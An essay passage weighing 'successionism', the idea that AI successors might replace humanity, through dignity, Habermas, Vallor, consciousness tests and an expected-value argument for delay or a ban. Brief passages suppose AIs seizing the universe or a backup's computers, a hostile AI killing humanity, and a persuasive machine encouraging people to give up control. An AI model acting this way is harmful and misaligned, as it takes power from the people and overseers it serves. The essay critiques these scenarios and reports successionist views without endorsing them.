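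Danaher used Scheffler's idea of a "collective afterlife" to suggest that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful. Whether they could depends on which projects we want them to continue. Any competent mathematician could finish a proof, whatever it was made of. A cure for cancer is useful only to beings with cells, and comic songs in Welsh need listeners who know Welsh and find the same things funny. A man who wants his grandchildren to run the family farm cares about descent. Most projects probably need human-like minds and values more than human bodies.

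Few projects need anyone to be around in a million years. The cancer researcher needs a few generations of patients, so Scheffler's argument supports keeping people much like us for centuries rather than forever. Those people will have their own projects, which will also need successors. Each generation can therefore make the same argument, but each could differ a little from the last, and the final generations might have no use for anything we began.

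### Dignity

Religious writers have a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on Catholic teaching, Leo XIV (2026) calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "What must not be lost". The next heading, "The limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person", places human limits beside human greatness instead of treating them as faults to remove. The heading after that identifies the authentic "more than human" with "grace and Christian humanism", so people are to rise above their present condition through God's help rather than engineering.

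In the Catholic tradition, every human being has dignity, a worth that comes from God, who made people in his image, and not from their intelligence, health or usefulness. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 Vatican declaration, calls this dignity infinite and holds that no circumstance can take it away. A machine far cleverer than any person would therefore not have a greater claim to exist, and an old man who can no longer recognise his children would have as strong a claim as ever. Kant's version doesn't mention God. He wrote that we can replace a thing that has a price with something equivalent, but that nothing is equivalent to a thing with dignity.

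Dignity strongly protects living people from anyone who would trade them for something better. In the Catholic version, it belongs to everyone born of human parents, whatever their abilities, so it mainly protects human descent. Christians have a further reason to value the human body, because they believe God took one. In Kant's version, dignity belongs to every rational being, presumably including posthumans.

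But respecting people's dignity doesn't by itself require that there be more people. A childless nun violates nobody's dignity. To show that humanity must continue, a Catholic needs further beliefs, such as that God has given humanity a lasting part in creation.

Some futurists also believe humanity has a part in a cosmic plan, but think that part will soon be over. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls this the "midwife proposal". One of its supporters was the scientist James Lovelock, who thought the cosmos favours intelligence and will eventually turn all its matter into information. He argued that electronic beings that think 10,000 times faster than we do could carry on this work, and that people should accept that "we have played our part". He expected these beings to keep us as something like pets.

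Dorobantu finds only a superficial likeness between this and the Christian idea that humanity is evolution becoming conscious of itself, and doubts that the cosmos promotes higher intelligence at all. Bernard Williams would have objected to both Lovelock and the pope, since both think humanity has some importance in the scheme of things. People who agree with Williams have no cosmic reason to think humanity should step aside, and they can't use the pope's reason for preserving it.

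### Designing those who come after

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more about who decides what our successors will be like than about what they will be like. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he discussed parents who choose their children's genes. A girl whose parents push her to play the violin can argue with them and eventually quit. If they selected her genes for musical talent, she can't argue with that decision, because it is already part of her. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought that because she and her parents could never swap the roles of designer and designed, the choice would damage the equality that free people should have with one another. He accepted gene therapy for serious diseases, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree to it.

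Habermas distinguishes a girl whose parents chose her genes from one who got her talent by chance. Neither girl chose her genes or can give her talent back, and they may have just as many options, but only the first has to live with someone else's plan. How bad that is probably depends on the plan. Parents who chose a good memory would leave her freer than parents who chose a talent for the violin.

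Habermas wanted to protect descent in which people are born without anyone having designed them. Engineers shape an AI's character in far more detail than parents could shape a child's, so an AI that became a person would have an even stronger complaint than the girl. This is a reason not to design our successors, but it also counts against a society that edits its embryos to keep them like us. Children with a genome fixed by law would be living with their ancestors' plan as much as improved children would. Habermas's argument therefore favours leaving descendants undesigned, even if they slowly lose their human form.

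### A humanism without fixed traits

In Vox, Sigal Samuel calls for "a new humanism" to oppose the successionists. An old-fashioned humanism would be open to the critical posthumanists' complaint that its "universal" human left most people out. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) defends the human without listing physical features. At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, how a system that lacks conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word "superhuman" makes people forget what they value about being human.

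In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor wants to preserve "autofabrication", or self-making, an idea she takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. On this view, humans have no fixed nature to live up to, so they have to keep deciding what to become and take responsibility for the result. She compares AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of what people have already done. A society that let them make its decisions would tend to repeat its past, including its old prejudices.

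Vallor never denied that machines could be faster or more accurate, so their great improvement at solving problems since 2024 doesn't answer her argument. Showing that they have experiences or can take responsibility would be a better answer. Her claim that an AI tool is "dark inside" is more certain than the evidence allows, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

Vallor's humanism protects one part of human mental organisation, the ability to reflect on our aims and change them. A finance minister who signs budgets that nobody in the ministry can check has lost some of this ability, though her body, ancestry and values are as human as before. But people who freely decided to become unrecognisable would be exercising it, so Vallor's view gives no general reason to keep human form. A conscious machine that questioned and remade its own aims could also share in what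 Vallor values, so Vallor would need some further reason to keep humans in control of the future.

### The forest successionist

In a parable from the debate over succession, someone walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and drones that would be greener and have more birdsong. The walker prefers real plants and, when asked why, says that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The successionist promises artificial plants with more of all these things, and calls the walker's attachment to real forests backward.

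The walker was never going to give a complete list. Likewise, hardly anyone could define love, happiness or a meaningful life exactly enough to trust a machine to increase what the definition mentioned and discard the rest.

One reader thought it was unfair that the parable's plants were plastic, and imagined a much better forest, where trees as tall as redwoods grow handholds for climbing and bear peaches or walnuts. Mushrooms glow along the paths at night, there are no ticks or mosquitoes, and the bears never attack anyone. Loggers have cut down about 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, so the forests people love today are poorer than they used to be. It would be strange to insist that nobody could improve them.

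This reply shows that a replacement could be better, but it relies on things that people who love forests already enjoy. They could visit the new forest and judge for themselves, which humanity couldn't do after being replaced. The same reader wouldn't replace every forest, because variety has value.

The parable comes with a bolder claim, that people may defend themselves and their descendants without proving that this is the best use of the universe. They may go on living, having children and holding power even if somebody shows that another arrangement would be better. This claim protects human descent. Similarly, a family that refuses to sell its house doesn't have to prove that it benefits more from living there than a richer buyer would.

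The reader who imagined the better forest also objected to this claim, because if every goal is beyond criticism, the strongest will get their way. AIs could claim the same right, and if they were stronger, they could take the whole universe in its name. The founders of AI companies could say that building superintelligence is their goal and that they owe nobody a justification.

These objections succeed against a right to pursue any goal, but a right to defend what one already has is narrower. The family may refuse to sell its house, but it may not seize the one next door. If conscious AIs existed, they could claim this right too, and people would have to respect it, but it wouldn't entitle the AIs to take what humans have. Similarly, a company that builds a machine able to displace everyone is doing more than defending its own line.

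Another reader felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and didn't expect either to be closer to their own values than the other. This reader doesn't have to exercise the right to defend one's lineage, but their indifference doesn't take that right away from people who do care about their descendants.

A family line can also end without anyone attacking it, as in the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The right to refuse offers doesn't protect a family whose members keep accepting them. To prevent that kind of loss, people would have to agree in advance that some things can't be sold, as democracies already do with votes.

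## What a successor would have to carry forward

Anyone who thinks humanity could one day step aside has to say what must continue for this not to be a loss. WIRED reported that Dan Faggella, at his San Francisco symposium in 2025, said a worthy successor must have consciousness and "autopoiesis", the ability to evolve and generate new experiences. He thinks most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and he wants a successor that could find it.

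A machine could have both traits without sharing our values, remembering us or asking our permission. We can judge how much each of these three matters by imagining a successor that lacks only that one.

### Successors with one thing missing

Suppose machines take over with everyone's agreement. They look after our libraries, treat one another fairly and compose music in styles we never thought of. They also hold funerals, but none of them is sad, because none of them feels anything. Nearly everything that matters would then have ended with the last human. The machines might still do some good by protecting animals, or by helping conscious life evolve somewhere else, but only because other beings could feel the benefit.

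If a successor lacked only the capacity for new kinds of value, the loss would be much smaller. Imagine kind, happy beings who can enjoy only what people already enjoyed in 2026. They play Mozart well and never tire of chess, but none of them could have invented the blues. If our ancestors of 100,000 years ago had left successors like this, nobody would have written a novel or known that novels were missing. Faggella is right that this would be a loss, since people keep finding new things to care about, but these beings' lives would still be well worth living.

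New kinds of value may arise without anything inherited from humans. In *Dignity vs. consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Meghan Sullivan writes that our minds "grasp truth, goodness and beauty", which she considers objective features of reality. If she is right, a machine with no connection to us might discover the same goodness we did, provided it had a mind that could grasp it.

Losing some human values would be worse than losing others. A successor that found music dull and admired magnetic fields instead would lack our tastes. Anyone who accepts Agar's species-relativism has a reason to regret that, but it would harm nobody. A successor that felt nothing when others were in pain would be far more dangerous, because it might fill the world with suffering, which would be worse than an empty world.

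Suppose that a fire destroys every human record just before the last people die. Their machine successors are kind and inventive, and had the people's blessing, but don't know that anyone came before them. This seems sad, even though the successors don't feel the lack. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. That is a loss for later readers, and also for Sophocles, who presumably hoped that people would go on performing his plays. It would also be doubtful that the successors had carried on anything of ours. They would be more like good people on a distant planet who happened to outlive us. Still, an heir doesn't need a complete record, since we continue much of what people began 5,000 years ago even though we have forgotten nearly all of them.

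*Why I am not a successionist* illustrates why a successor can be morally good and still be objectionable if nobody chose it. In its example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with our own evolution from apes, in which a lineage changed from within. But descent is only part of the difference, because the llamas also acted without the chimpanzees' consent. The story would be much less disturbing if the chimpanzees had all understood and agreed to what would happen.

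A company that switched on a perfect successor overnight would wrong people even if everyone then lived in comfort. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this kind of succession as humanity giving up its ability to set its own goals. Williams calls a handover of control "extremely unpopular" with the public, so an honest vote would probably go against it today. Opinion could change, but the way it changed would matter. Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that worshipped AI, shows that some people might give up control out of reverence, and a persuasive machine could encourage them. Even a sincere majority could not consent for everyone else, because the right to raise a neighbour's taxes by vote does not include a right to agree to the neighbour's sterilisation.

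### Bach's longest game and Bratton's planetary process

Some guests on Faggella's podcast would carry forward something that doesn't obviously include consciousness. One is the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, whose episode was called *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained the idea of longer and shorter games by comparing a cancer with the body it grows in. The cancer plays a short game because it usually dies with the patient it kills. Bach wants agents that play the longest possible game, which is to "keep entropy at bay as long as possible, by doing interesting stuff". Entropy is roughly disorder, and every living thing uses energy to hold it off.

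This resembles the original meaning of autopoiesis, a word the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts. But surviving for a long time doesn't make something valuable. Cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 are still dividing in laboratories. They have lasted more than twice as long as she lived, and nobody thinks they matter more than she did. So the value in Bach's proposal must come mostly from the "interesting stuff", which has to be interesting to someone.

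Bach has also said that consciousness "is not as important as we think it is", in an interview quoted in *Joscha Bach on synthetic intelligence annotated*. His example is a sleepwalker who gets up and makes dinner. Faggella could accept this claim, since it is about what a brain can do without consciousness rather than what makes a life worth living. But it makes a worthy successor harder to recognise, because if a brain can do most things without consciousness, a very capable machine might have none.

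The philosopher Benjamin Bratton pays less attention to any single successor. In The Trajectory's *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, he argues that intelligence is a planetary-scale process and isn't exclusively human or biological. According to *Benjamin H. Bratton*, he thinks evolution favours forms of life that are good at making their surroundings artificial to capture energy, matter and information. He relates this to autopoiesis, in which a system makes and maintains itself, and allopoiesis, in which it makes something else, as a car factory does. Today's AI is a product of allopoiesis, since people build its chips and data centres. An AI that built and repaired its own would have more autopoiesis, Faggella's second trait.

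If only the planetary process has to continue, almost any succession would qualify. Intelligence on Earth could continue even if everyone now alive died and nothing that replaced them felt anything. Bratton's view helps explain where our successors might come from, but we would need another standard to judge whether they were worthy. Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI, uses a gentler image in The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*. A new cell can join a body without replacing it, so his image suits coexistence better than succession.

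### Whether the human spirit lives on in training data

The AI company researcher at the New York symposium asked for much less than Faggella. He was content for the human spirit to live on only in AIs trained on our text, and told Vox, "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it."

Writing can preserve a surprising amount of a culture. Hebrew had almost no native speakers for well over a thousand years, but people made it an everyday language again around 1900, largely because they still had its books. The revival also required parents who wanted to speak Hebrew to their children. A language model might similarly preserve enough of our culture for someone to take it up again, but there would have to be someone who wanted to.

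The text is also a poor sample of humanity. Most people who ever lived left no writing, and many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages hardly appear online. Even people who write a lot leave out much of what matters to them, such as how their mother laughed.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the suggestion that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space, so that something of humanity would remain if people on Earth died out. A time capsule of this kind would preserve more than training data does, because it would hold instructions for human bodies as well as our writing. But it would be strange to say that the human spirit lived on in a capsule that nobody ever opened.

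*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Neither preserved records or habits nor great changes settle whether a later entity continues an earlier one. Somebody has to decide what counts as continuing. If we were extinct, only the AIs could decide, and they would be judging their own claim to continue us.

Whether the human spirit survives also shouldn't depend on how we group the steps. Suppose we say that it survives a change if at least 80% of it remains. Each generation of AI learns partly from text that the previous one wrote, and keeps 90% of the spirit that the previous one had. Every generation passes the test, but if we count three generations as one change, they fail it, because only about 73% remains. The test would give contradictory answers even if we could measure the spirit.

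The researcher's view would be more convincing if the AIs were conscious and cared about what they had inherited.

### Why nobody can yet test for consciousness

People know that they are conscious, and they assume that others are too because others have similar brains, behave similarly and describe similar experiences. Language models don't have brains like ours, and their descriptions are poor evidence because a model trained on millions of accounts of toothache can describe the pain convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Developers can also train a model to deny that it is conscious, so its denials are equally hard to interpret.

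Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a way around this in 2017. Researchers would keep a system from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it could understand ideas such as leaving one's body or surviving death. If it came up with such ideas unprompted, that would be evidence of consciousness. But today's most capable models were trained on what people say about consciousness, and removing every trace of it from their training data would be extremely difficult. Failing the test would also prove little, since a conscious animal such as a cat would fail it too.

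Another approach is to examine how the machine works internally. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. On one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, so researchers could check whether an AI shares information internally in this way. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree. They think consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran. Researchers who agree about everything a machine does could therefore still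 disagree about whether it is conscious.

Experts are just as divided. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that self-awareness seems to him "a natural dividend of increasing intelligence", so he doubts that a superintelligence could lack consciousness. But a self-driving car tracks its own position and speed, and few people think it has experiences, so some kinds of self-awareness may not require consciousness. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence" in an episode of The Trajectory. Bach wants to treat machine consciousness as a testable hypothesis, according to a post by the Lifeboat Foundation. This is sensible, but researchers would first have to agree on what result would refute the hypothesis.

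### Whether to wait for an answer

A rough calculation shows why learning more could be worth a long delay. Suppose replacing humanity is worth 100 if the successor is conscious and 0 if it isn't, the chance that it is conscious is 60%, and keeping humanity is worth 50.

- Replacing humanity now is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.
- Keeping humanity whatever the truth turns out to be is worth 50.
- Learning the truth first is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, because people would go ahead only if the successor was conscious.

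Waiting may be dangerous, though. If there is a chance *r* of losing everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 60 as long as *r* is below 25%. The cumulative risk would reach 25% after about 29 years at 1% a year, or after almost 288 years at 0.1% a year.

These figures assume a perfect test. The table shows how they change if the test is sometimes wrong, at the same rate for conscious and unconscious machines.

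| How often the test is right | Value of testing first | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 25% |
| 90% | 75 | 20% |
| 75% | 67.5 | 11% |
| 60% | 60 | None |

If every machine could pass the test by repeating what people say, we would learn nothing from the result, however long we waited. So waiting is valuable only if people use the time to find a better test.

The calculation leaves out the rights of living people, which matter more than anything in it. If the successor were certain to be conscious, replacing humanity would score 100 against 50, even if every person on Earth objected. But a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. We should therefore first rule out any plan that, without consent, kills people or takes away their homes or their say over their future, and compare only the plans that remain.

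Consciousness could also make succession worse. Suppose the 60% chance that the successor is conscious consists of a 50% chance that it is happy and a 10% chance that it is miserable, which would be worth −100. Replacing humanity now would then be worth only 40, less than keeping it. Learning which kind of successor it was before deciding would be worth 75.

The calculation also leaves out coexistence, which might be better than either option if there is room for both kinds of being. It leaves out the good lives people would lead while they waited, and it assumes that replacement is safe, though a successor might be destroyed by the same dangers as its makers. Finally, somebody has to choose the numbers, and a successionist and a parent of small children would probably disagree about the 50.

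### Reflection, admission or a ban

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself reasonably safe from extinction and then begin a "long reflection", taking as long as it needs to decide what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. One advantage of waiting is that some evidence only comes with time. In Miller's interview *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (2026), Nyholm points out that AI is too new for us to have many statistics about its long-term effects on people.

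Robin Hanson objects that only a very powerful world authority could stop everyone from acting during a long reflection, and that it might never give up its power. People could also lose influence gradually while they reflected, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, until they could no longer make the decision. A long reflection would therefore need limits on AI from the start.

Under James Hughes's "conservative immigration policy for machines", machines would earn legal personhood by meeting his conditions of consciousness, rough equality and a shared morality. People would learn from the first few before admitting more. The policy doesn't require anyone to decide the fate of humanity. The equality condition would exclude a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else, even a kind one.

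Citizenship would be hard to extend to beings that can copy themselves. In a country with ten million voters, a machine that made eleven million copies could win every election, so the law would have to limit copying or give all the copies one vote between them. Hughes's policy also needs a test for consciousness, which does not yet exist. If officials wrongly rejected a conscious machine, its owner could go on treating it as property, so it would make sense to forbid apparent cruelty to machines long before giving any of them a vote. Two American states, Idaho and Utah, have moved the other way by passing laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

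A lasting ban on succession needs no test, because it would exclude conscious and unconscious successors alike. It would protect living people's rights and prevent an irreversible mistake. But in the calculation above, keeping humanity permanently is worth 50 and learning the truth first is worth 80, so a permanent ban loses value if a good successor is possible and people would freely choose one. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* similarly objects that it is too early to rule out every form of succession, but also urges great care before any irreversible change.

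A ban would also be difficult to enforce, because the work might just move to places where the ban didn't apply. Vox reports that several of successionism's wealthy supporters want to escape the control of democratic governments, for instance by founding independent "startup cities" or colonies in space.

There is a case for one exception, a backup that would start only after the last human had died. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes replacing humanity with something "better", but accepts that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. A backup would displace nobody and could continue some of our work after a plague or an asteroid impact. It would be much less useful if a hostile AI had killed us, because that AI would probably try to take the backup's computers. The backup would also have to be very hard to start early, by accident or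 on purpose.

A strict ban can be temporary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A ban on succession could have similar conditions, including a reliable test for consciousness and protection for everyone who refused to take part. Later generations could lift a mistaken ban, but they could not bring back people who had been wrongly replaced.
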